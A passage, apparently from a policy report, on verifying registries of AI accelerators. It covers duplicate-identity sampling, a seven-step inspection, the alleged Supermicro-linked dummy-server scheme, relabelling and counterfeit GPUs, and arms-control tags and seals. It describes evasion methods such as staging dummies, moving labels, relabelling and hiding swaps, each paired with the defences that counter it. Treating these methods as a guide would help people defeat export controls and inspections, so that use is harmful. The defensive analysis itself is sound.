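A one-minute test each week takes 0.01 per cent of a chip's time, but interrupting a large training run takes longer than the test. If saving the model, running the test and restarting took 15 minutes, weekly tests would use about 0.15 per cent of the chip's time, and daily tests about 1 per cent.

The telemetry researchers also kept the computing tasks running alongside a language model, which noticeably increased power use and slowed the model. The memory test had little effect on either, but a 60 GB block leaves only 20 GB of an 80 GB H100 for other work. A registry could reduce the burden by testing between jobs, as long as the operator could not predict the test dates.

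An operator's normal work can provide similar evidence without extra computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists unnecessarily slow declared work as a possible sign of large-scale undeclared computing. A training run that should take 30 days on 1,000 chips would take 50 days on 600. The operator could blame inefficient software, so the verifier would need a reliable estimate of how fast the work should run.

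Extra accelerators in a secret building do not reduce the declared site's capacity, so inspectors cannot detect them by testing that capacity. Inspectors have to find the accelerators themselves, or at least read their identities.

### Finding duplicates by random readings

Take the earlier example of an owner who gives each of 10,000 identities to two accelerators. Suppose inspectors can choose at random from all 20,000 and read the identities of 200. These 200 readings form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Each chip has one duplicate among the other 19,999, so the expected number of matching pairs is 19,900 / 19,999, or about 0.995. The chance of finding at least one match is approximately

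1 − e^(−0.995) ≈ 0.63.

About 350 readings, less than 2 per cent of the chips, would raise this to 95 per cent. A sample this small is enough because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of readings.

The calculation depends on whether inspectors can reach both copies. They will never find a duplicate by reading chips only at the declared site. If they can also reach 1,000 of the hidden chips and choose at random from all 11,000, 200 readings have a 28 per cent chance of revealing a match.

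Inspectors who found the secret building could read one chip there, look up its entry and immediately have a colleague at the declared site ask for the same chip, so they would not need to rely on a chance match. Chance matches are more useful when readings come from places that have no particular chip assigned to them in the registry, such as customs posts, repair shops and resale markets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors should choose this sample on the production line instead of from the registry, because a chip that was never enrolled has no registry entry to select.

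Searching for chips that have already left the factory is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent to specific facilities. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would probably find more.

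According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 10,000 hidden accelerators in the example would be close to this limit. The owner could split them between two buildings and might still be able to use them for one large training run, as Scher and Thiergart warn.

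## Inspecting sites for swapped units and dummies

Inspectors who reach a rack or warehouse still have to tell real accelerators from lookalikes. US prosecutors allege that a smuggling network exploited this difficulty at least twice in 2025. The case involves three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs.

### The Supermicro-linked case

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, bought about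 $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. It alleges that a logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor for an audit in late 2024, according to Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (2026).

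Supermicro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China, and the defendants filled rented warehouses with dummy servers. Sun allegedly said the job would take about 100 people, with forklift operators and a shuttle bus. He later reported that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. If each real server held eight GPUs, a common number, the dummies stood in for nearly 17,000 accelerators.

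In December 2025 an officer from BIS, the US export control agency, came to inspect Company-1's purchases. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them. According to Gerut, Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

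Surveillance cameras recorded the two men preparing the dummies. The prosecutors did not explain in their announcement how they got the footage or what first led investigators to the scheme. It is unclear whether the BIS officer believed what he saw. Supermicro's chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the scheme had deceived federal authorities, but the prosecutors describe only an attempt to pass the inspection. A BIS freeze on all shipments to Company-1 was in force when prosecutors filed the indictment, according to Quartz (2026).

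Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea supports the claim that a conspiracy existed but does not prove the prosecutors' allegations against Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang was still a fugitive in October (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). An investigation led by Supermicro's board found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

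Supermicro's compliance worker was allegedly away being entertained at Company-1's expense during the August audit. If so, the audit was a poor test of how convincing the dummies were. A registry should therefore choose the inspectors itself, send at least two and check who their escorts are. The more basic weakness was that the servers were in boxes, identified by labels and unable to answer a challenge. A registry that also ran remote checks would have noticed that thousands of expensive accelerators had never come online.

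### The inspection, step by step

An inspection that could withstand this kind of staging would have seven steps.

| Step | What it exposes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Choose units without notice | Dummies and false labels that the owner has no time to set up | Any deception already in place |
| Switch the unit on | A non-working dummy | A dummy with a cheap computer inside |
| Read the identity from the accelerator | A moved label; an unregistered accelerator that reports its own identity | A device that returns a copied number |
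| Send a fresh challenge | A copied number or a recorded answer | A relay, or a device with a copied key |
| Match the answer to the position in the rack | Another machine answering for the chosen unit | A copied key inside the chosen unit |
| Run a performance test | A slower chip with a copied key | An equally fast accelerator with a copied key |
| Mark the unit | A later exchange, or a second showing of the same unit | Any exchange before the marking |

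Inspectors should select units at random in two ways. They should pick entries from the registry and go to each accelerator's recorded location, which reveals missing units. They should also pick racks or boxes on the site and look up the units they find in the registry, which reveals units with no entry. Accountants check warehouse stock in both directions for the same reason. Inspectors should walk to each unit themselves, because an operator who fetches units can present the same one twice.

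Switching on a server is easy in a working data centre but awkward in a warehouse, because an eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kW, several times as much as an ordinary wall socket supplies. Inspectors could choose a few boxed servers at random, have them taken to a suitable rack nearby, and accompany them there. If the operator has no suitable rack within reach, the inspectors should ask why the servers are in the warehouse.

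The owner's software can report any identity number for a chip, so inspectors should start the server from their own disk before reading it. If the accelerator is a removable card, they can put it in their own computer instead. Many data-centre GPUs are modules that share a large board, and moving one takes too long for a routine visit. If the modules stay in the owner's server, its start-up firmware runs before the software on the inspectors' disk, and a capable state might alter that firmware to interfere with the readings. Inspectors could move a few modules to a trusted machine as a check on the rest.

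On site, inspectors can make a relay much harder by disconnecting the network cables before sending the challenge. The owner would then need a hidden radio or a disguised connection, perhaps through the power cable. An inspector who suspects a radio can test the unit inside a metal enclosure that blocks its signals.

**Matching the position.** The software may report the right rack and slot even when the answer comes from elsewhere. A simple test is to cut the power to one server and challenge all the identities in the rack again. Only the eight identities that belong to that server should stop answering. If all eight still answer, another machine holds the keys or is forwarding the challenges. If other identities also stop answering, that server was answering for accelerators elsewhere.

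A timed set of large matrix multiplications takes a few minutes and will expose a cheap computer that uses stolen keys to pose as an accelerator. The unit must stay disconnected from the network during the test, or the owner could send the work to a faster machine. Inspectors should send units that give strange results to a laboratory for closer examination.

The final step, marking, requires tags or seals, which arms control inspectors have used for decades.

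### Exchanging a registered unit for an unregistered one

If an owner takes a good accelerator and leaves an older or partly broken one in the rack, the performance test should detect the swap, provided the substitute is slower than the normal range for working chips of the registered model.

An owner may have reasons to swap a registered accelerator for an equally good unregistered one, even though his computing power stays the same. A registered chip comes with a clean history, so a foreign buyer might pay more for it. If inspectors examine memory snapshots, as in Shavit's scheme, the owner may also want to hide what a chip has been used for. Before a visit, he could replace 1,000 registered accelerators used for forbidden training with 1,000 unregistered ones that had not been used for anything suspicious.

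The challenge exposes both kinds of exchange unless the owner has extracted the registered chip's key. If he has, his easiest option is to have software on the server answer the challenge for the substitute. If the inspectors start the server from their own disk, that software does not run, so he would have to alter the start-up firmware or the accelerator itself.

An A100 cannot sign, so inspectors would need a readable ECID or an enrolled timing fingerprint to identify it. Without either, they would probably miss a swap between two A100s in similar condition. Marking chips at enrolment is therefore more useful for A100s than for newer chips, because the mark may be the best evidence of identity an inspector can get.

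### When units can move

Suppose an owner has declared 1,000 accelerators at each of two sites but has only 1,200 in total. Inspectors visit the first site on Monday and find 1,000. The owner then moves 800 to the second site, relabels them, and shows the inspectors 1,000 again on Wednesday. Inspectors who visited both sites at the same time would find 800 of the 2,000 accelerators missing. If they checked only five random entries at each site, the owner would escape detection at most 0.6 per cent of the time, however he divided the 1,200 between the sites.

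Device keys also prevent this trick, because a unit from the first site cannot sign for an entry at the second. But an operator could still keep a registered accelerator at a secret site for most of the year and return it for inspections. It would pass because its key is genuine, its speed is right, and it is in the correct slot when inspectors arrive. Only a surprise inspection or evidence from the time between visits can expose this.

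The more notice the owner gets of an inspection, the farther away the secret site can be. At 70 km/h, a lorry covers 1,680 km in 24 hours. The owner also needs time to install the accelerators. If 800 accelerators fill 100 servers and a pair of technicians takes half an hour to install each server, five pairs would need ten hours. With two hours' notice, they could install only 20 servers, even if the lorry was already outside.

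New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, dealt with the same problem by giving the inspected country an hour to stop moving missiles out of a site once inspectors had named it. At a data centre, inspectors would also need to stop anything from coming in. They could keep the loading doors sealed from their arrival until they finished. On a large site, they should also seal each hall after checking it, because a technician could otherwise move checked servers to the next hall.

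Inspectors can sometimes make a surprise return visit a few days after an inspection, at little extra cost. An owner who brought accelerators back to the site only for the inspection will want to send them away again as soon as it ends. The chance of a second visit means he has to leave them in place or risk inspectors finding an empty rack.

### Identifiers, tags and seals from arms control

Under New START, the United States and Russia each marked their intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers with unique identifiers made of letters and numbers. They exchanged lists of these identifiers and told each other when the weapons moved. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors read the identifiers on site and compared them with the list.

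Anyone with paint or a metal stamp can copy such an identifier. New START could rely on it partly because a spare missile is hard to build in secret and few places can house one. These constraints apply less to accelerators, since many ordinary buildings can hold a few hundred servers, and the Supermicro-linked case suggests that a network can obtain thousands of replicas. The useful part of the treaty for a registry is the routine of exchanging lists, reporting movements and sending inspectors at short notice.

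Around 1990, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a tag for missiles that is much harder to copy. The inspector paints a patch of clear plastic containing tiny reflective mineral flakes onto the missile, and the flakes settle at random angles. A device photographs the patch under lights from several directions, and different flakes shine in each photograph. On a later visit, the inspector repeats the photographs and compares the two sets. A forger would have to place every flake at the right angle, and peeling off the patch should disturb the pattern. The tag is in effect an optical physically unclonable function, so the inspector can check it without using the missile's electronics.

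A tag of this kind would have defeated the use of the hair dryer if the inspectors had photographs from before the servers reached Company-1. But it would identify only the surface that carries it, so a tag on a server's case would not reveal that somebody had removed the accelerators inside. To detect that, inspectors need a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened a container since they closed it.

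An attacker defeats a seal by opening it and then restoring or replacing it without the inspector noticing. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 types of seal, including some used for nuclear materials, and found that one practised person with simple tools could usually defeat them within minutes. Expensive high-tech seals were often no better than cheap ones. The team also found that inspectors do much better if they know the likely attacks on the particular seal and the traces those attacks leave.

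Johnston's preferred remedy was a seal that stores a secret number and erases it when opened. An ordinary seal shows opening through damage, which an attacker can repair or hide. To defeat an erasing seal, the attacker would have to restore a number he never knew. A server has the power and electronics for such a seal, but the seal would need a battery in transit, as a tamper-detecting enclosure would.

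### Heat, repairs and numbers

Heat limits where a tag can go. An H100 module can draw 700 watts, so a cooler covers the top of its package, and inspectors would have to remove the cooler to see a tag there. A tag on the cooler would identify only the cooler. The best place is probably across the joint between the cooler and the board, where separating them would tear the tag. The tag's plastic would have to survive years of heating and cooling without cracking, conditions it would not face on a missile in a silo.

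Missiles sit undisturbed for long periods, but technicians regularly open servers. At CNAS's estimated failure rate of 5 per cent a year, a site with 1,000 accelerators would have about 50 failures annually, and technicians would also open servers to replace faulty fans, memory and network cards. Each legitimate repair would break a seal, and if a dishonest owner can explain every broken seal as a repair, the seals lose most of their usefulness. The registry could allow only trained technicians to reseal a server, require them to photograph it before and after, and send inspectors to a random share of recently repaired machines.

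A registry may have a million accelerators, whereas New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Sealing each server instead of each accelerator cuts the work by a factor of eight. Sealing a whole rack cuts it further, but a larger sealed unit has to be opened more often. Where spare parts allow repairs to wait, newer liquid-cooled racks, which hold 72 GPUs that work as one machine, may be the most practical unit to seal.

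### What an inspection costs the operator

The operator will probably worry first about secrecy, because an accelerator's memory may hold a customer's private data or a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The operator should therefore save the work and clear the memory before inspectors connect anything. If the visit also includes Shavit's memory snapshots, the inspectors have to secure those first, since clearing the memory would destroy them.

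An inspector's disk could copy data or leave malicious software behind. To reduce this risk, both sides could agree on the disk's contents in advance. The inspectors could then bring two identical disks and let the operator choose one to examine, while they use the other under supervision and leave it at the site. The inspection software needs to output only signatures, times and test results, which the operator can read before the inspectors take them away.

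Interrupted work may cost more than the inspectors do. Take a site with 1,000 accelerators in 125 servers, all working on one training run that stops if any server stops. Suppose that:

- saving the work and starting from the inspectors' disk takes 15 minutes, the performance test 10 and restoring the run 15, with all the chosen servers doing each at the same time;
- a pair of inspectors then spends 10 minutes at each server on the challenges, the power test and the seal;
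- an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour.

If K pairs of inspectors check S servers, the whole site is idle for

40 + 10S / K minutes.

Inspectors may not need to check every server. If the owner has replaced all 56 accelerators in seven servers, a random sample of 43 servers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those seven.

| Servers checked | Inspectors | Hours idle | Inspector hours | Lost rental value |
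|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 | 2 | 21.5 | 43 | $54,000 |
| All 125 | 8 | 5.9 | 47 | $15,000 |
| 43 | 2 | 7.8 | 16 | $20,000 |
| 43 | 8 | 2.5 | 20 | $6,000 |

Eight inspectors need only slightly more total working time than two, and they avoid most of the interruption to the operator. At $40,000 each, the accelerators are worth $40 million, so even the most expensive inspection in the table costs the operator about 0.1 per cent of their value. An operator with many small jobs would lose less, because it could stop only the servers under inspection.

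A yearly visit of the last type to 1,000 such sites would take about 20,000 inspector hours, or about a dozen people working full time. Travel, training and waiting at the gate could easily make the total several times larger. The sample is also less reliable for detecting a small theft. If the owner has replaced the accelerators in only one server, inspectors would have to check 119 of the 125 servers for the same 95 per cent chance of finding that server.

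## Recognising relabelled and counterfeit accelerators

An inspector may find an accelerator with no registry entry and no trustworthy label in a repair shop or a seized shipment. The inspector has to establish its model and grade before anyone can decide whether the registry should cover it. Laboratories have long done this for ordinary chips, and some of their methods also work on accelerators.

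### Types of counterfeit chip

Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) distinguish seven types of counterfeit chip in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*. A recycled chip comes from a used circuit board but is sold as new. A re-marked chip carries false markings, often those of a better grade. An overproduced chip was made beyond the number in the factory's contract and sold without permission. An out-of-specification chip failed the manufacturer's tests. A cloned design is a copy made from stolen plans or by taking the original apart, whereas a clone in a registry copies one chip's identity. The last two types are chips with forged documents and chips that somebody has altered to leak data or malfunction.

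Recycled and re-marked chips together made up more than 80 per cent of counterfeiting incidents across electronic parts in general, though that figure predates the black market in AI accelerators. These types are probably the most common among counterfeit accelerators too, because neither requires a factory.

A registry can recognise a recycled accelerator more easily than an ordinary buyer can. If the chip signs with its own key, the registry can use that key to look up the chip's history. For older models without such a key, wear may provide some evidence. In a simulation that Guin and colleagues describe, one signal path was about 10 per cent slower after one year of use and 17 per cent slower after four. In another study they review, a classifier separated new processors from artificially aged ones every time, using 49 measurements on each of 313 chips. These were factory measurements,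 such as the lowest voltage at which a chip works, so an inspector would probably need the manufacturer's help to repeat them.

Tehranipoor, who co-wrote the survey, told Semiconductor Engineering that recycling is easy to detect if the designer includes an "odometer", a very cheap circuit that records the chip's use. One version has a small circuit that ages as the chip runs, and compares it with a reference circuit that ages less. Designers cannot add an odometer to existing chips.

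Out-of-specification accelerators are plausible because a die that fails to qualify for any product may still compute. Overproduction is harder, since the extra dies would also need memory and time on a packaging line. But an overproduced accelerator is physically genuine, so it can pass every test described below. Guin and colleagues point out that a dishonest factory can hide extra chips by reporting more failures than occurred. A working copy of an H100's design is the least plausible type because making one would take a very advanced factory, though copying only the outside is much easier.

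### Overstated and understated labels

People who sell a poor chip as a good one do it for the price difference. TechSpot reported that fraudsters had disguised a gaming card worth about $700 as an RTX 4090, which retails for $1,599. The buyer is the victim, and so has good reason to test the card. An owner who replaces a registered accelerator with a cheap look-alike makes the same false claim to an inspector.

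A smuggler usually declares a good chip as something that needs no licence or registry entry. The buyer knows what is in the box, so the disguise only has to fool customs officers and inspectors.

An owner can make a fast chip run slowly, but cannot make a slow chip run much faster than its design allows. A speed test therefore shows that a chip is at least as fast as the result. It can expose a slow chip labelled as a fast one, but a slow result does not confirm that a chip is as slow as its label says.

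Suppose a registry covers every chip above a certain speed, and an owner limits an H100's power until it runs just below that speed. An inspector would measure the chip's speed accurately, but the owner could remove the limit after the inspector left. The registry should therefore base its threshold on the chip's design and on the grade permanently set in its fuses.

### The relabelling case of December 2025

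The best-known case of understated labels became public on 8 December 2025. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China.

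The criminal complaint alleges that people working for another man, Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, removed Nvidia's labels in several US warehouses and replaced them with labels carrying the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists the descriptions as "adapters", "adapter modules" and "contactor controllers". A third man, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company. Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty when The Wire China reported on the court documents in early 2026.

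The goods were baseboards, large circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs. One of Hsu's orders was for 300 boards, carrying 2,400 GPUs, for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 per GPU. In February 2025 BIS agents stopped the first part of this order in Atlanta, and Hsu switched to a network of warehouses around New York. Investigators found five shipments that workers had relabelled there. An undercover agent watched the work at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, Covering Katy News reports.

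The disguise was fairly easy to detect. Believing that thieves had taken the seized GPUs, the smugglers offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. According to The Wire China, a team allegedly organised by Yuan came to check the goods on 27 May. They opened the "SANDKYAN" boxes, compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels, and were satisfied. A customs officer with similar photographs could probably have recognised the boards too.

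The Justice Department says the workers removed the original labels, while The Wire China reports that they covered them. If the labels were covered, an officer could peel off the new sticker and read the original serial number. The published allegations describe changes to labels and papers, not to the chips, so switching on the GPUs would presumably still have revealed their true identities. This check is difficult at a port because a baseboard needs a suitable server to run.

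Relabelling may be common. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually import GPUs legally into a third country, such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. He does not say how many chips are smuggled this way.

### Counterfeit graphics cards

The best-documented cases of overstated labels involve gaming cards. In October 2018, GPU-Z, a free program that identifies graphics cards, began warning of fakes based on 14 older Nvidia chips, according to Gizmodo Australia. Fraudsters had altered the cards' firmware to make the cards report a more expensive model. Most of these cards were on sale in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards*.

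More recent fakes also imitate the chip's appearance. In June 2025, a Chinese repairer found that three of four RTX 4090s sent to him contained older chips with altered engravings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician*. The customer had paid about $1,394 for each card. None of the three fakes worked, and on at least two of them the QR code on the chip package was slightly too high.

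A better fake, which also did not work, reached a US repair shop in April 2026. Somebody had ground the old markings off the processor and memory chips and laser-engraved convincing new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake*. A microscope revealed the grinding and a badly cleaned solder pad. The small capacitors around the processor were arranged as on an older generation.

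A card that fails when switched on won't fool a buyer who tests it before paying, but it could still pass for a working card if an inspector only looks at it. Prosecutors in the Supermicro-linked case describe a cruder version, in which genuine labels were moved to dummy servers.

These cases show how well a forger can imitate a chip's surface, but they are weaker evidence about fraud with working accelerators. The substitution was easier because the older and newer gaming chips fit the same connections on the board. Accelerator buyers often order hundreds and can test them together. The H100 also has a firmware signature check, which should make the reported model harder to alter than on the gaming cards of 2018.

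### Tests from cheap to destructive

The main test standard for suspect parts is SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016). It applies, for example, when a buyer decides to use parts that nobody can trace back to the manufacturer. According to Azarian's *SAE AS6171* (2022), the standard lists 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit. If a laboratory has no information about the risk, it uses a default set of ten tests. Five are visual, two analyse materials with X-rays, and the other three are an X-ray image, an internal inspection of an opened chip and a basic electrical test at room temperature.

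The default set has a target confidence of 65 per cent. This is an average over the defects relevant to that type of part, so the share of counterfeits the tests catch can be higher or lower. If a fake had two independent defects and the tests had a 65 per cent chance of finding each, they would miss the fake about 12 per cent of the time (0.35²). They would always miss a fake that had none of the listed defects.

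There is little data on how often these tests are wrong. Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, listed unbiased data on how well the tests work among the field's remaining needs. Guin and colleagues report that one laboratory called a chip counterfeit and another called it authentic, because much depends on the examiner's judgement.

The standard also fits accelerators imperfectly. It was written for individual parts, but an accelerator package normally arrives soldered to a board, and in 2022 the committee was still developing methods for whole assemblies. The default electrical test measures steady voltages and currents, although running an accelerator's normal workload is often easier and more informative.

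| Test | What it can expose | What can still pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings, size and weight | Old markings under new ones, wrong layout, missing parts | A careful copy; a lower grade of the same design | Minutes, plus removing the cooler to see the package |
| Electronic identity | A good chip under a false label; an old chip that cannot sign | A device with a copied key | Minutes in a working server |
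| Memory size and speed | Missing, cheap or faulty memory | Another model with similar memory | Usually minutes |
| Behaviour specific to a design | An older or different design | A lower grade of the same design | Minutes, plus a genuine chip for comparison |
| X-ray image | A missing die or one of the wrong size | A lower grade of the same design | Removing the board, and a genuine chip for comparison |
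| Opening the package | A different die under convincing markings | A lower grade of the same design | The chip itself and hours of laboratory work |

Visual inspection starts with a magnifying lamp or a microscope at less than 10x magnification. This can reveal old markings, or the mark of a heat sink on a supposedly new chip. Forgers blast markings off with fine powder, and the traces can take 200x magnification or more to find. Weighing a chip may reveal that its package is empty, but a forger can add metal to make up the weight.

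The identity test includes the signed challenge and, where the test port works, the ECID. Counterfeiters now copy serial numbers, packaging and simple chip behaviour, according to SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), which reports a talk by Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security.

A memory test should write different data to every part of the memory and then read it all back, because software can report more memory than the accelerator has. On an earlier fake RTX 4090, at least one memory chip held 256 MB instead of 2 GB, according to TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam*.

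SAE International's *AS6171/5 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* (2022) describes how a laboratory compares an X-ray of the package with a known genuine example. The comparison has to be precise because different chips can be nearly the same size. The older chip in the TweakTown case measured 628 mm² and the genuine one 608 mm², a difference of about 3 per cent. The dies of Nvidia's A100 and H100 are closer still, at 826 and 814 mm². Manufacturers could help by supplying the registry with reference images of each model.

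Opening the package gives the clearest view of the die, but the owner loses an accelerator worth between $23,000 (the price in Hsu's order) and $40,000 (CNAS's figure). A detailed examination with an electron microscope typically takes more than eight hours. Inspectors should open only a few chips whose other results conflict.

### A lower-grade chip that reports a higher model

Contradictions between what a card reports and what it contains have exposed many fake gaming cards. W1zzard, an administrator of the forum run by GPU-Z's publisher, explained one warning about a card sold as an Nvidia NVS 300. That model has 16 cores and a GT218 chip. The card's identification number matched the GT218, but the card reported 24 cores and contained a GT216.

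Closely related chips are harder to tell apart. In another reply, W1zzard described a card whose number belonged to a GF116 but whose chip was a GF106. The two are so similar that firmware for one runs on the other. He told the owner not to worry if the card worked, but a registry would still need to correct the entry.

Suppose someone presents a plug-in card as an H100 and its firmware identifies it as one. The card might really be an A100, which is a different design. Or it might have an H100 die with only 108 working multiprocessors, the blocks that do the computing, instead of the 114 on a genuine H100 card. This second card is a hypothetical reject with normal memory. The table uses Nvidia's nominal figures for the 80 GB cards. An inspector would instead use measurements from known cards, since real programs run below the nominal speeds.

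| Measurement | Genuine H100 card | A100 posing as an H100 | H100 die with 108 working multiprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported model | H100 | H100 | H100 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Time to read all the memory once | 39 ms | 41 ms | 39 ms |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 756 | 312 | About 716 |
| 8-bit floating-point matrix instructions | Work | Fail, or run slowly in imitation | Work |
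| Die in an X-ray or opened package | H100 | A100 | H100 |
| 114 equal tasks, one per multiprocessor | One round | Two rounds | Two rounds |

Memory tests would barely distinguish the A100 from an H100, but arithmetic tests would do so easily, because the A100's clock would have to run 2.4 times as fast to reach the claimed speed. Its rounding would also differ from an H100's, and it could not answer a signed challenge.

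The reject would pass every test of the design, because it has the instructions, rounding and die of an H100. Its arithmetic is only about 5 per cent slower, and an owner could hide that by raising the clock speed by 5.6 per cent. A correctly labelled H100 with poor cooling might be even slower.

Counting rounds avoids this problem. The inspector gives the chip k equal tasks, each large enough to fill one multiprocessor. If one task takes t seconds and U multiprocessors are working, the whole set takes about

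⌈k / U⌉ × t seconds,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 114 tasks, a genuine H100 card finishes in about t. The reject runs 108 tasks first and the other six afterwards, so it takes about 2t. Raising the clock by 5.6 per cent shortens this only to 1.9t. The inspector compares the time for 114 tasks with the time for one task on the same card, so a uniformly slow clock does not cause a false alarm. Even one missing multiprocessor would force a second round.

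The test works only if the inspector's own software runs on the server. In a remote check, the owner could split the six leftover tasks among all 108 multiprocessors. The work would then take 1.056t, and the faster clock would hide the difference.

The reject might also have a genuine device key, so the registry would have to check the chip's grade in the enrolment record. If the factory scrapped the die before enrolment, the key would have no entry, and the registry should treat the card as unregistered however fast it runs.

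## Replacing, retiring and revoking identities

An owner who replaces a broken accelerator has a legitimate reason to change the registry, but a dishonest owner can use the same process to hide a swap. The registry therefore has to track each failed chip until someone returns or destroys it. It also needs a procedure for chips whose keys can no longer be trusted.

### How many accelerators fail

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report failures in a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and faults in a GPU or its memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, the yearly rate per GPU was

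2.3 × (214 / 678) × 365 / 8,000 ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 per cent. The replacement rate could be lower, because one bad GPU can interrupt a job several times and some faults need no new hardware. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance.

Other published figures vary widely. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that the operators of 128 second-hand V100s, an older Nvidia model, had to replace one GPU in a year. That is 0.8 per cent, but with so few GPUs the true rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM for hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, which may include parts other than accelerators.

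At CNAS's rough estimate of a 5 per cent annual failure rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 5,000 legitimate identity changes a year, or about 14 a day. Counting failures is a poor check against false reports, because an owner whose true rate was 3.3 per cent would have 3,300 failures and could report another 1,700 healthy chips as failed without exceeding the total the registry expected.

The rate can also jump for legitimate reasons. Titan, a US supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, at first had about one GPU failure a week. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that, at the peak of a later problem, it was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. By July 2017 its operators had replaced about 9,500 GPUs, some of them before they failed. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card, outside the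 GPU chip, so many of the discarded cards probably held sound chips.

### How a repair can hide a swap

A server in a large data centre has more than 100 replaceable parts, according to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's repair system. For a suspected CPU fault, technicians first reseat the part, then swap it, then swap the motherboard, with tests in between. If they followed the same order for an accelerator, reseating it would not change its registry entry, but swapping it would require a new one. A new motherboard would not change the accelerator's key but could break its recorded link to a host. If they replaced a whole tray of eight GPUs because of one fault, eight entries would change and seven of the removed GPUs might still work.

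An owner can report a healthy chip as failed, install the authorised replacement and keep both, or declare a broken chip destroyed and then have it repaired. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen firms in China that repair Nvidia AI chips, mostly H100s that the United States does not allow to be sold there. One firm repaired up to 500 a month and charged $1,400 to $2,800 each (Reuters, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). At those prices, repairing a $40,000 chip is well worthwhile. Nvidia cannot legally service restricted chips in China, so its records would not show these repairs.

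### Replacing a failed chip

A registry could require six steps:

1. The owner reports the failure, with the time and the error records. The registry suspends the entry, so the chip no longer counts as working.
2. A technician photographs the old unit and puts it in a sealed container.
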